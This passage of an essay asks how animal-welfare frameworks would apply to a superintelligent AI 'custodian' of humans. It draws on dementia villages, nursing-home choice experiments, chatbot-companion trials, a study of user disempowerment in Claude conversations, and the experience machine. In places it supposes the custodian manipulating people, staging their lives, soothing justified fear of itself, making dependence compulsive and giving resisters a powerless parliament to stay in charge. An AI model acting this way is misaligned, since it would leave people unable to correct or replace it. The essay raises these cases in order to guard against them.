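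The philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers a good reply to this. Ways of life differ greatly, but some needs recur in nearly all of them, and a list can name those needs without fixing how people meet them. Her list of central capabilities has ten entries: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation, or living with and for others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment, both political and material. A capability is a real opportunity to do something, so a person who has food but chooses to fast still has the capability to eat. For adults, Nussbaum wants governments to secure the opportunity and let each person decide whether to use it.

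Nussbaum applied the list to animals in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) and argued in *Justice for Animals* (2023) that each species needs its own version, based on its form of life. Wilkins considers the teleonome compatible with the core of this approach. Nussbaum's list therefore connects the animal frameworks with political philosophy. It also adds practical reason and political control, which no farm list includes.

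The list is better than a time budget because its entries leave room for invention. "Play" covers chess, football and games not yet invented. But such a broad entry also lets the custodian decide that one sports hall is enough. Amartya Sen, the economist who began the capabilities approach, declined to endorse a fixed list because he thought each society should settle its priorities by public discussion. His objection is more serious with a custodian, which could apply one philosopher's list to everybody for centuries.

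Having no list would also be risky. People who have gone without something for long enough may stop wanting it, and a custodian could then conclude that they never needed it. Nussbaum defends her list partly as a protection against such adaptive preferences. It seems reasonable to let people amend her ten entries and use them to assess the custodian, but to forbid the custodian to use them to assess people, so that a hermit who avoids both play and affiliation would not have to explain why.

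### Violence is normal too

Wilkins lists coercive mating, predation and the guarding of food among the evolved behaviours that may cause predictable harm if keepers don't restrict them. Humans also fight, bully and kill. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the world had about 5.8 homicides per 100,000 people in 2021. At that rate, the town of 10,000 would have a killing roughly every two years, compared with about one every 40 years at Japan's rate. Japan achieves this without altering anyone's brain, so low violence is evidently within the range of normal human life, and a custodian that protected people from murder would not be suppressing their nature.

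It is harder to decide where the custodian should stop. Boxing, strict parenting, ruthless business competition and cruel jokes all involve some aggression or domination. A custodian with a general duty to remove these from human behaviour would have to judge everyone's character, and the easiest way to fulfil that duty would be to give people a drug that made them docile. Human societies already limit aggression and domination through their laws, often badly, and they can change those laws. The custodian should therefore stop violence that human law forbids and leave the rest to the people concerned, although some lawful cruelty would continue. Where the law permits serious violence, as many countries' laws long did with rape in marriage, the custodian should help victims who ask for help.

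### Work, science and parenthood with nothing at stake

In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum describes a zoo that gave its tiger a large ball on a rope so it could use its predatory abilities without killing a gazelle. The tiger probably loses little. People often lose more from a substitute, because they care about the result as well as the activity. A nurse wants the patient to recover, and would feel cheated to learn that the patient was an actor.

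Fajzel and colleagues classify activities by the outcome that motivates them, so a parent minding a toddler and a paid nursery worker count as doing the same thing. Suppose a man hoes a field every day, and the custodian secretly throws the crop away because it has better food. He thinks he is growing food, but he is only getting exercise. Economic activity takes up 2.6 hours of the average human day, and a custodian that could do all of it better could prevent any of that work from achieving its purpose while people's time budgets stayed normal.

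The custodian cannot fix this by making the stakes real again, because it would be monstrous to let children go hungry so that farmers could feel useful. Some work will therefore lose its importance, and the custodian should say so openly. People can still set themselves challenges. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and thought that games would be the main occupation in a world where machines met every need. Chess has remained popular since computers overtook the best players, but the Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that one reason was that nobody could defeat AI. Both reactions are reasonable, and both depend on people knowing how well the machine plays.

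Science raises a similar problem. If the custodian already knows how to cure a disease, it must not hold back the cure to keep biologists busy. If it knows the answer to a question that interests only a few astronomers, they may ask it not to tell them, just as crossword solvers avoid looking at the solutions. But one astronomer who asks for the answer can spoil the search for the others, so those who want to work unaided need to agree that none of them will ask. Even then, some scientists would lose their main reason for doing research, which was the hope of being the first to know.

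Parents would be the easiest to deceive. The custodian could let a couple raise their daughter while secretly undoing every mistake, for instance by talking to her at night after each unfair punishment. She might turn out happier, but her parents would be wrong about what they had done for her, and she would be wrong about who had brought her up. Open help would not mislead people in this way. A lifeguard makes a beach safer, but swimmers can see the lifeguard and still do their own swimming.

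### De Hogeweyk

The founders of De Hogeweyk, a nursing home in Weesp, near Amsterdam, for people with advanced dementia, set out to give residents a normal life. Its managers began to change the home in 1993 and reopened it in 2009 as a small village with houses, streets, gardens, a supermarket, a pub, a restaurant and a theatre. According to Costello, in *Does this extraordinary Dutch community hold the secret to a good life*, its 188 residents live in groups of seven. Each household cooks its own meals and does its own laundry, and a care worker buys the groceries at the village shop, sometimes with residents' help. About 40 per cent of residents use wheelchairs, and staff or volunteers push those who need it, so residents go out to concerts instead of having entertainment brought to the ward.

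The founders based their idea of "normal" on each resident's earlier life rather than on the species. Staff ask what music, food and routines each new resident used to like, and match people to houses with similar habits. This gives every person a separate baseline, which is better than any average. The lifestyle categories still go out of date quickly, and their number has fallen from seven to four. *Innovation Pathways for Age-Friendly Homes in Europe* reported that the Indonesian style of house would soon disappear because fewer old people from the former colony were left.

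A baseline taken from a person's past suits residents who live there for about two years on average, but it would suit a 20-year-old much less well. A custodian that arranged her surroundings around what she had liked so far would make it harder for her to change.

The evidence that the village works is weaker than its fame suggests. A review by Canada's drug agency, CDA-AMC (2019), found no published evaluation of De Hogeweyk. One founder told the agency that the share of residents on antipsychotic drugs had fallen from about 50 per cent before the village existed to about 12 per cent in 2019. That would be a large benefit, but the figures are the founder's own, and other changes in care over those years may have contributed to the fall.

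Researchers have studied a similar village in south-west France more closely. *Healthcare Utilization Among Older Adults With Dementia in France* (2026) compared its residents over two years with a statistically matched group in ordinary nursing homes. In each quarter, 6.4 per cent of the villagers went into hospital, against 11.1 per cent of the others. The villagers' stays averaged 10.5 days, against 15.2, and 9 per cent of them died in hospital, against 31 per cent. The study did not assign people to homes at random, so the villagers may have been healthier in ways the matching missed. The village also has the equivalent of 131.5 full-time staff, plus 80 volunteers, for 120 places, according to *Rencontre internationale du Village Landais Alzheimer* (2025), a press release from its funder, the Département des Landes. Such generous staffing might have produced much of the benefit even in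 an ordinary nursing home.

Hospital figures also don't measure whether residents like their lives, and accounts of this can differ depending on who gives them. *Assessment of innovative living and care arrangements for persons with dementia*, a review of small homelike settings, describes a study in which both nurses and relatives thought residents had more to do than people on regular wards. Only the relatives thought residents felt more at home. Adams and Chivers (2021), in *Deception and Design*, quote a man whose sister lived at De Hogeweyk. Her daughters could sleep at night because they knew she was safe, but they wrote that she was restless.

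Adams and Chivers also make the critics' case against the village's pretence. A wall with a single entrance surrounds the village, and they describe its staff as trained nurses dressed as cashiers. They argue that the residents know only the world inside the wall, unlike someone reading a novel, who knows it is fiction. Critics often compare the place to *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film about a man who doesn't know his home town is a television set.

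Eloy van Hal, one of the founders, rejects the comparison. He told Costello that the hairdresser is a real hairdresser, that residents pay for what they buy, and that outsiders use the restaurant and vote there, because it houses the local polling station. CDA-AMC adds that staff avoid uniforms to make the place feel less medical, not to deceive anyone. But van Hal was less categorical in an earlier *Guardian* interview, reproduced in Afflictor's *It Was In Its Early Days, Dubbed A Truman Show*. He said of the village's normality, "We pretend it is," and admitted that the illusion sometimes failed, for example when residents tried to pay the hairdresser, found they had no money and became confused.

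Van Hal is right that much of village life is real, since residents eat the bread and get their hair cut. The locked entrance is hardest to call normal, because residents cannot go out alone. The Hogeweyk's website, *normal life for people living with severe dementia*, calls the village "just like any other neighborhood", a description that omits this restriction. Van Hal told Costello that he would make the village more open if he were designing it today.

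The village street at one British day centre, by contrast, really is a set. Its shops sell nothing and hold objects from the 1920s to the 1980s. In *Evaluating the Impact of the UK's First Day Center Dementia Village*, Readman, Collins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 staff and 11 people with dementia. Most described benefits. For example, a pram in the post office led some clients to talk about childbirth, which taught staff about their lives. Some clients found the pretence confusing. One man who had developed dementia before 65 valued the street's workshop because he used it to do real maintenance around the building. The study was small, two of the centre's senior staff helped to run it, and it excluded people who could not consent, who may be the most likely to mistake the set for a real street.

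Some illusions may still be justified for people with advanced dementia. *When Deception Promotes Dignity* defends using them to calm residents and keep them safe, provided that designers take care with such a vulnerable group. That defence depends on an illness that stops people from coping with the truth, so it does not justify a custodian staging the lives of healthy adults. De Hogeweyk suggests that the custodian could instead provide a real shop with real bread, staff who answer honestly, and a gate that opens.

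### Replacing the keeper

People have probably always resisted those who try to rule them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed dozens of small-scale societies and found that their members commonly ridiculed, disobeyed, deserted or even killed men who tried to dominate the group. Richard Lee met a mild form of this among the Ju/'hoansi, who told him for days that the huge ox he had given them for Christmas was a bag of bones. One of them explained that they treated their own best hunters the same way, because a man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief.

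If this is normal human behaviour, a custodian that grants people the freedom to express it has granted them the freedom to end its custody. The farm council cannot have meant anything similar, since a farmer mends the fence after a pig breaks through it, even though the pig is behaving normally. A custodian that wanted to stay in charge could restore the word "most" to the text and treat resistance as the exception. Or it could give people something like the tiger's ball, such as a parliament that holds fierce debates but has no power.

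Protecting resistance could allow a violent faction to overthrow a custodian that most people wanted to keep, and then rule them worse. Human law can forbid violence against a custodian as it does against a government. But people, rather than the custodian, should decide which kinds of resistance are lawful, because the custodian has an interest in the answer. They also need a political voice strong enough to make the custodian follow their decision.

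A rewritten duty could read:

*People may live in any way that human law allows, including ways that nobody has tried before, and the custodian gives them the space, materials and time to do so. It may not hold anyone to a standard of normal human life, or change human nature to make people easier to satisfy. It may not stage anyone's work, discoveries or family life, or secretly undo their results. People may criticise the custodian, refuse to cooperate with it and try by peaceful means to replace it.*

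"Normal behaviour" is an incoherent standard for humans, because no baseline defines it and each new invention changes it. The purpose behind the freedom, a life with something worth doing in it, still applies to humans if the duty protects what people choose to do instead of what humans usually do. A custodian that tried to preserve normal human life as it found it would be dangerous, even if its records of that life were accurate.

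## Company, choice and dealings with the custodian

Assessors using the fourth of the Five Domains look at what an animal is trying to do and whether it succeeds, so they depend less on a list of normal activities than they would under the freedom to express normal behaviour. The domain covers an animal's dealings with its surroundings, other animals and humans. For people in a custodian's care, it would cover dealings with their surroundings, other people and the custodian.

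### Choosing options and setting them

Mellor and colleagues use "agency" to mean voluntary, goal-directed action, and more specifically an animal's tendency to engage with its surroundings more than its immediate needs require, which gives it knowledge and skills for later. A well-fed cat that investigates a new cupboard is showing agency in this sense. The definition suits people whose custodian meets most of their needs, since they can still be curious.

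An animal welfare assessor sees only what the animal does with the things in its pen. The keeper chose those things, and the animal has no way to ask for something else. Similarly, a tenant who picks one of twelve flats doesn't decide what the options are, as a tenant who helps to plan the building does. A custodian could keep giving humans more options forever without letting them help decide what those options are.

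The best-known experiment on choice in an institution tested mostly the first kind. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported on 91 residents of a nursing home in Connecticut. The administrator told the 47 residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives. They could arrange their rooms as they liked, choose a plant to look after and see a film on either Thursday or Friday. He told the 44 residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy. These residents also received plants, which the nurses watered, and saw a film on a night the staff chose. Three weeks later, nurses who did not know the purpose of the study rated 93 per cent of the first group as improved, against 21 per cent of the second.

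When Rodin and Langer went back after 18 months, seven residents in the first group (15 per cent) and 13 in the second (30 per cent) had died. They reported the difference as clearly significant in 1977, but published a correction the next year because they had miscalculated the statistical test. On the correct calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. The design was also weak because each treatment went to a whole floor, so one unusually good nurse could have explained much of the result.

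Later tests had mixed results. Richard Schulz, another psychologist, studied the effect of student visits on about 40 residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose when the student came and for how long, some only knew the schedule in advance, some had unannounced visits, and some had no visits. Those who chose did better than the last two groups, but no better than those who knew the schedule. After the visits ended, the first two groups declined steeply, while the other two stayed much the same.

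In 2010 Craig Knight, Catherine Haslam and Alexander Haslam came closer to testing the second kind of choice, with 27 people moving into a new care home. Residents on one floor decided together how to decorate their lounges and corridors, while residents on another floor had no say. The first group reported better wellbeing and used the shared rooms more, but the study was tiny and again compared whole floors.

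The evidence that choice keeps people healthy is thin, and a drafter should not base the duty to offer choice on it anyway. A custodian that offered choices for the sake of health could limit them to small matters such as plants and film nights, or withdraw them if a pill worked better. Schulz's follow-up suggests that losing control may be worse than never having had it, so the custodian should not grant choices on a trial basis.

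Nobody wants to set every option, so the custodian can go on proposing things as long as people can add to the list. When it says something is impossible, it should give reasons that they can challenge. If a town has to decide between a theatre and a clinic, the residents need to draw up the shortlist as well as vote on it. Otherwise, a superintelligence could predict how they would vote on each possible shortlist and offer the one that led to the result it preferred.

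### The company of other people

The farm council asked for company of the animal's own kind, which an orphanage provides. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is strong evidence that children need more. In the early 2000s, the American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah studied 136 children aged 6 to 31 months who lived in institutions in Bucharest. They randomly assigned half to foster families and half to remain in institutional care. The project recruited and paid the foster families because the city had almost no foster care.

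At four and a half, average IQ was 73 in the institutional group, 81 among the fostered children and 109 among Bucharest children who had never lived in an institution. At three and a half, 49 per cent of the fostered children were securely attached to their carer, compared with 18 per cent of the institutional group. Children who moved to a family earlier did better on several measures.

Critics asked whether researchers should leave any child in an institution for the sake of an experiment. The team replied that without the study, none of the children would have had these foster families, and that it did not stop the authorities from moving children in the institutional group to families when places became available. Many did move, but the researchers still counted them in their original group, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of family care.

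Foster care changed a child's food, play and conversation as well as its company, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. But the institutions already had plenty of other children and a changing staff, and lacked an adult who stayed. A custodian that raised children in groups, with excellent machines to look after them, would be relying on a machine to take that adult's place, and the children would suffer if it could not.

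For adults, the clearest limits on isolation come from prisons. The Nelson Mandela Rules, the UN's minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners, define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without "meaningful human contact". The 2015 revision bans it for more than 15 days in a row and allows shorter periods only as a last resort and with independent review. The Rules do not define meaningful contact. Experts who met at the University of Essex proposed that it should be face to face, be more than fleeting and allow for empathy, which would exclude a guard passing a tray through a hatch.

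The custodian should have a duty not to isolate people, but it should leave them free to isolate themselves. A novelist who shuts herself in a cottage for three weeks has as little contact as a prisoner in solitary confinement, but she can leave when she wants. If a human health authority quarantines someone, that person should still be able to see visitors through a window.

The custodian should not guarantee anyone company, because company requires another person's consent. If nobody wants to have dinner with a disagreeable man, the custodian could keep that guarantee only by forcing someone to. It can instead introduce him to people, pay for his travel and, if he asks, tell him why others avoid him.

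### AI companions

The custodian could more easily relieve this man's loneliness by keeping him company itself. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. But those experiments measured relief right after a conversation, or over a week at most.

In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a longer trial. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or unrestricted conversations. Voice seemed to help at first, but its advantage over text shrank among heavy users. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The chatbot may not have caused this, because participants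 chose how long to talk and lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better than not using one.

Two newer studies had better comparisons. Elizabeth Dunn's group at the University of British Columbia assigned nearly 300 first-year students to text a supportive chatbot every day for two weeks, to text a random fellow student, or to keep a short journal. Only those who texted a fellow student ended up less lonely than the journal writers. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ran trials with about 3,500 people and varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with its user. A month of regular conversations did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health, although relationship-seeking versions made them more attached to the AI.

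These results concern the chatbots of 2025. A superintelligent companion might be wittier and more attentive than most people's friends, and might cure loneliness. It would also give people a reason to neglect their friends. Someone whose closest friend is the custodian has nobody independent to talk to when the custodian treats them badly. Mellor and colleagues note that strongly bonded pets can suffer separation anxiety when they lose human company. A custodian could cause a devoted user similar distress by going quiet, and win an argument that way.

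If a housebound widow wants to talk at four in the morning, the custodian should talk with her. It should also keep offering her ways to meet people, which she may decline. It should not count itself as her company, because it would then have no further reason to make those offers.

### From handling animals to dealing with people

Mellor and colleagues group the qualities of a good keeper under attitude, voice, aptitude, and handling or control. *The Welfare of Dogs as an Aspect of the Human–Dog Bond*, a review of research on dogs, explains them. Keepers who lack these qualities can make a dog anxious, helpless or panicky. The table adapts each heading for a custodian.

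| Heading | A good keeper of a dog | A good custodian of people |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Confident, caring, patient, kind and sensitive | Patient with slow or repeated questions, and only as confident as the evidence allows |
| Voice | Calm, clear and encouraging | Truthful and plain, including about bad news, and open about being the custodian |
| Aptitude | Experienced and skilled | Skilled, but ready to admit mistakes and let outsiders check its work |
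| Handling and control | Gentle, with insightful firmness and restraint, and a focus on rewards | Gives adults reasons and does not train them |

The first three need only modest changes. A calm voice at the vet's may give a dog a false idea of what will happen, but this does little harm because the dog has no decision to make. A human patient has to decide whether to have an operation, so the custodian must not use a soothing tone to make it seem safer than it is.

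Handling is different because its purpose with animals does not carry over to humans. According to the review, the right qualities in a handler produce a "bonded, alert, and responsive animal". That is a sensible aim for a dog that has to walk beside traffic, but adults who were bonded and responsive to a custodian would be easy to govern. A custodian that praised people whenever they agreed with it would still be training them, even though rewards are kinder than blows. The model also gives higher scores for frequent and long contact with the keeper, which would encourage a custodian to make itself hard to avoid.

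A ban on manipulation needs a test, since every conversation influences people somehow. One test is whether the influence would still work if the custodian explained it. Telling a man that his roof leaks would pass, but mentioning his dead father because grief makes him more agreeable would fail, since he would be on his guard if he knew the reason. The test is incomplete, because a superintelligence could wear people down with honest arguments alone. The rule for patients who have refused treatment also helps here, since it requires the custodian to stop arguing once an adult has said no.

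Keepers also play with their animals. In *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016) consider what games a superintelligence might choose to play with people. In "friendly games", which both sides enjoy and usually join by choice, the superintelligence could set up a worldwide treasure hunt, or stage car chases and take the wheel if anyone was in danger. In "domination games", such as bullfighting, the weaker side suffers or has no choice. They use tickling to show how a friendly game can become a domination game. A child enjoys it at first, then cries for the parent to stop, and the parent may not notice the change. A custodian should therefore end a game as soon as a player tells it to.

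### When people hand over their decisions

Even a custodian that never manipulated anyone could end up running some people's lives, because they would ask it to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week of December 2025.

By this definition, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it leads them to false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Deferring to an expert is not disempowering by itself, and losing a skill need not be either. For example, a sailor who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still be fully in charge of the voyage.

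The researchers could rarely tell what users really valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three counts. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, or the user systematically left moral judgements to Claude or let it make decisions in many parts of life. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

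Severe cases were rare. The most common, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If everyone in the town of 10,000 had one conversation a day, that would still mean seven or eight cases a day. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, but less than 1 per cent of those on software did.

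Some users asked Claude what to write to someone they were courting. Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending. These users returned for the next message, sometimes more than a hundred times in one conversation. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

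Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was well below average where users had visibly acted against their own values or accepted judgements that were not theirs, since many of them said they regretted it. But it stayed above average where users had come to believe something false, presumably because they had not found out.

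These figures are approximate. Claude graded its own conversations, and its grades were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of cases, but one level can separate mild from moderate. The researchers saw single conversations from one company's users, so they would have missed anyone who regretted the advice later and did not come back to say so. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

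The ratings still matter for a drafter because they show that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a custodian is leaving people in charge of their lives. A custodian that relied on approval would have an incentive to take over more decisions and to agree with people when they were wrong. People can judge whether a message sounded like them, but they cannot recognize that a belief is false while they still hold it. Independent human reviewers would have to look for false beliefs in conversations that people volunteered, since a right to inspect everyone's conversations would destroy privacy.

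Sharma and colleagues allow that people may simply have a robust desire to defer. If so, forbidding all deference would be paternalistic. Adults already hand over large parts of their lives when they join an army or a monastery. But a monk can leave, and his brothers live under the same rule. Someone who hands decisions to the custodian should be able to take them back at any time, and should stay practised enough to make them.

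### What developers have written about dependence

Two AI companies have published standards that deal with this problem. Anthropic's, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models. It allows reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should help them do that instead. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Under the constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people visit because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, which includes not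 moralising or being paternalistic.

In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its standard, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user sees it as a kind of companion. Neither users nor businesses that build on the models can override the section, because it is at the highest level, "root". In August 2026 OpenAI updated the Model Spec again, with clearer principles on how its models should relate to teenagers.

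The two standards would often lead to the same reply. Either company's model could comfort the widow at four in the morning and ask about her friends. The standards differ if she has thought about her reliance on the AI and is content with it, because Anthropic's wording can allow that reliance while OpenAI's discourages it whatever she thinks. OpenAI's rule is easier for an outsider to check, but it gives less weight to an adult's considered choice. Under Anthropic's test, the AI may have to guess what she would endorse, and a custodian that guessed for everyone would be taking the role of Conitzer's ant council. A custodian would do better to ask her, and to ask again from time to time.

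Both companies wrote for an AI that people can correct, not for a custodian. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about the world, but for now they rank not undermining human oversight above its other values. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats benefiting humanity as the company's aim, not as a goal for its models to pursue on their own initiative. Users of either company's AI can also switch to a competitor. Someone drafting a custodian's duties can borrow the companies' rules of conduct, but the rules would be weaker if people could neither correct the custodian nor leave it.

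A further proposal would let people ask for more guidance than either standard gives by default. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should actively help people to flourish as well as avoid harming them. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a person authorises the system to help them live up to their own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. The custodian could nag a man who has asked for help to drink less, while leaving alone a neighbour who enjoys his wine.

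Consent matters here, but it may matter less over time. Isaksen and colleagues warn that people who accept persuasion from an AI, even for their own good, may stop being able to tell their own values from those the AI wants them to have. After ten years of guidance, the man's renewed consent would partly result from the custodian's influence. Each authorisation should therefore cover one stated goal and expire after a fixed time, and he should discuss renewing it with people rather than with the custodian.

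A duty covering all three kinds of dealings could read:

*People decide what their options are as well as which to take, individually in their own affairs and together in shared ones. The custodian may propose options, and must explain any refusal. It may not keep people apart or force anyone into company, and it helps those who want company to find it. Every child has lasting human carers. Adults may have AI companions, but these do not count towards the duty to help people find company. The custodian tells the truth, says when it is the one speaking, and influences people only by means that would still work if it explained them. Anyone may hand it decisions for a limited time and take them back at will.*

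Domain 4 can apply to people if it is reworded. Agency has to include deciding what the options are. Company has to mean relationships that people enter freely, since a custodian that guaranteed everyone company would have to force some people to provide it. The requirements for a keeper's attitude, voice and aptitude become standards of honesty and patience for the custodian. Even gentle handling is dangerous for adults, because it is meant to make them respond as the custodian wishes.

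## Fear, distress and positive mental states

A good stockman does not beat cattle, shout at them or chase them onto a lorry. This part of the farm council's freedom from fear and distress applies to people unchanged. A custodian should never torture, threaten or humiliate anyone, or frighten people into obeying it. It can meet this duty from the first day because the duty concerns only its own conduct. The UN Convention against Torture (1984) already holds governments to a similar ban, with no exceptions, even in wartime.

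The custodian should also spare people needless anxiety by telling them promptly what it knows and what it is about to do. A woman should not wait three weeks for a biopsy result that the custodian worked out on the first afternoon, and a family should not wake to find machines digging up the street without warning. Life should still hold some surprises, and Mellor and colleagues recommend a balance between predictability and novelty for animals. Some people enjoy being frightened, on roller coasters for example, so the duty should stop the custodian from imposing fear but let it supply some on request.

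The council's provision of "conditions and treatment which avoid mental suffering" is difficult to apply to a superintelligent custodian. A farmer can do little about an animal's suffering except change its conditions and treatment, but a custodian could also change a suffering person's mind directly.

### Grief and reasonable fear

When a man's wife dies, he suffers, and unless the custodian could have saved her, treating him better would not have prevented his suffering. To guarantee him freedom from distress, the custodian would have to numb his grief, hide her death from him, or have kept him from loving her much.

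Philosophers call an emotion *fitting* when it matches the facts, as fear matches danger and grief matches loss. Fitting emotions can still be unbearable. If a widower cannot sleep or eat, he may want company or a sedative, and the custodian should offer both. But it should not treat his grief as a fault to correct, because the grief fits his loss.

Fear reflects how an animal perceives its situation, and that perception can be accurate. A farmer who finds the hens panicking looks for the fox and mends the fence. A custodian should likewise look for the danger before it tries to calm people.

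The danger may be the custodian itself. People who depend on it for food, medicine and heating, and who cannot inspect its motives, have reason to be afraid even if it has never harmed anyone. A duty to prevent fear would give the custodian a reason to soothe them. If a survey found that the share of residents who fear it had fallen by half, that result alone would not show why. The fall would be good news if independent engineers had found a way to check the custodian's plans. But if the custodian had found a more reassuring tone of voice, the fall would be bad news, because people would have lost a warning.

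Some fear of the custodian will be irrational, and people tormented by that fear may want treatment. But the custodian should have no part in diagnosing it. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and counted a wish to reform society among the symptoms.

The duty should therefore cover the causes of fear and leave the capacity for it alone.

### What makes a life go well

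The fifth domain, mental state, makes felt experience the measure of welfare. According to Mellor and colleagues, the 1994 version named only thirst, hunger, anxiety, fear, pain and "distress". "Distress" was a deliberate placeholder, because many scientists did not yet accept the study of animal feelings and a longer list might have put them off. Later versions replaced it with specific feelings and added pleasant ones.

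Philosophers have long disagreed about whether felt experience is also all that matters in a human life. In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted the main positions into three groups that philosophers still use. According to *hedonism*, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Under *desire theories*, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, even if they never find out. Under *objective-list theories*, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better even for someone who takes little pleasure in them or doesn't want them.

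Suppose a novelist dies believing that her last book has failed, and a year later it becomes a classic. For a hedonist, the book's success makes no difference to how well her life went, because she never experienced it. On a desire theory, if she wanted readers, her life went better than she knew. On an objective list theory, writing a great book was an achievement even while nobody was buying it.

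The fifth domain is closest to hedonism, though it also counts feelings such as interest and confidence. Its designers built it for animals and do not claim that it captures human well-being.

A powerful custodian could abuse any of these accounts. If it aimed at pleasure, it could drug people. If it aimed at satisfied desires, it could replace people's desires with ones that are easier to satisfy. If it followed an objective list of goods, it could force everyone to attend chess lessons and concerts. A drafter therefore needs protections that don't depend on which account is right.

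### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who published it in 1974 and revised it in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* sets out the later version. A machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You choose the programme, plug in for the rest of your life and forget that you did so. Everyone else may plug in too, so nobody needs you outside. If experience is all that matters, you should plug in. Most readers refuse, and many philosophers took this as proof that people care about reality as well as about how life feels.

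Later experiments weakened that conclusion considerably. The table shows the share of people who chose the machine, which depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

| Who asked | The choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter the machine, in Nozick's 1974 version | 16% (13 of 79 students) |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter it, in a shorter version | 29% |
| De Brigard | Stay in it, when the real you is in a maximum-security prison | 88% (21 of 24 students) |
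| Weijers | Put a stranger in it who has already spent half his life there | 55% |
| Weijers, later survey | Enter it | 42% of 140 American adults |
| Weijers, later survey | Enter it, after family and friends have entered their own | 68% of 101 American adults |

In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. Few of those told that their real life was in prison wanted to leave, but even among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, only about half did. If people valued reality as highly as Nozick thought, nearly all of the Monaco group should have chosen to leave. De Brigard suggested that they were showing *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer things as they are. The same bias would explain why people who think they live in reality refuse to enter the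 machine. In a recent chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that people may also be averse to risk.

De Brigard's groups had only 24 students each. In the stories, as the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out, people who leave the machine also lose everyone they know. Students who chose to stay may have done so for their friends' sake rather than out of habit.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the biases from Nozick's thought experiment one at a time. Removing irrelevant details lowered support for reality by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself lowered it by another 12 points, as did adding that the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine. After all three changes, a small majority favoured the machine. Weijers concluded that this fairer version gives no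 strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters.

The last two rows, from Weijers (2018) in *Experience Machine Experiments*, support Smith's point. Acceptance rose by 26 points once the people outside were gone, so company was probably much of what the others valued in reality.

For someone drafting these duties, the most worrying result is how strongly people's starting point affects whether they choose a simulated life. A custodian could plug people into a simulation at birth, ask them as adults whether they wanted to leave, and truthfully report that most did not. So it should never make a simulated life anyone's default.

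People's choices would also affect one another. In the town of 10,000, about 4,200 residents would accept the machine at the rate in Weijers's first online survey. The others would then have fewer friends to stay for. At the rate in the second survey, the total would rise to 6,800 once everyone's family and friends had gone. Real choices could differ greatly from questionnaire answers, but a custodian could empty a town this way without forcing anyone.

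A ban would still go too far. Nozick asked readers to imagine an ordinary life, but someone with years of untreatable pain might reasonably prefer the machine. In Nozick's first version, users came out every two years and chose again, which suggests a safeguard. Nine per cent of those who refused in Weijers's test gave reasons such as how depressing the exits would be. But the exits make continued consent possible, since a person who has forgotten the real world cannot agree to stay out of it.

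### Drugs and electrodes

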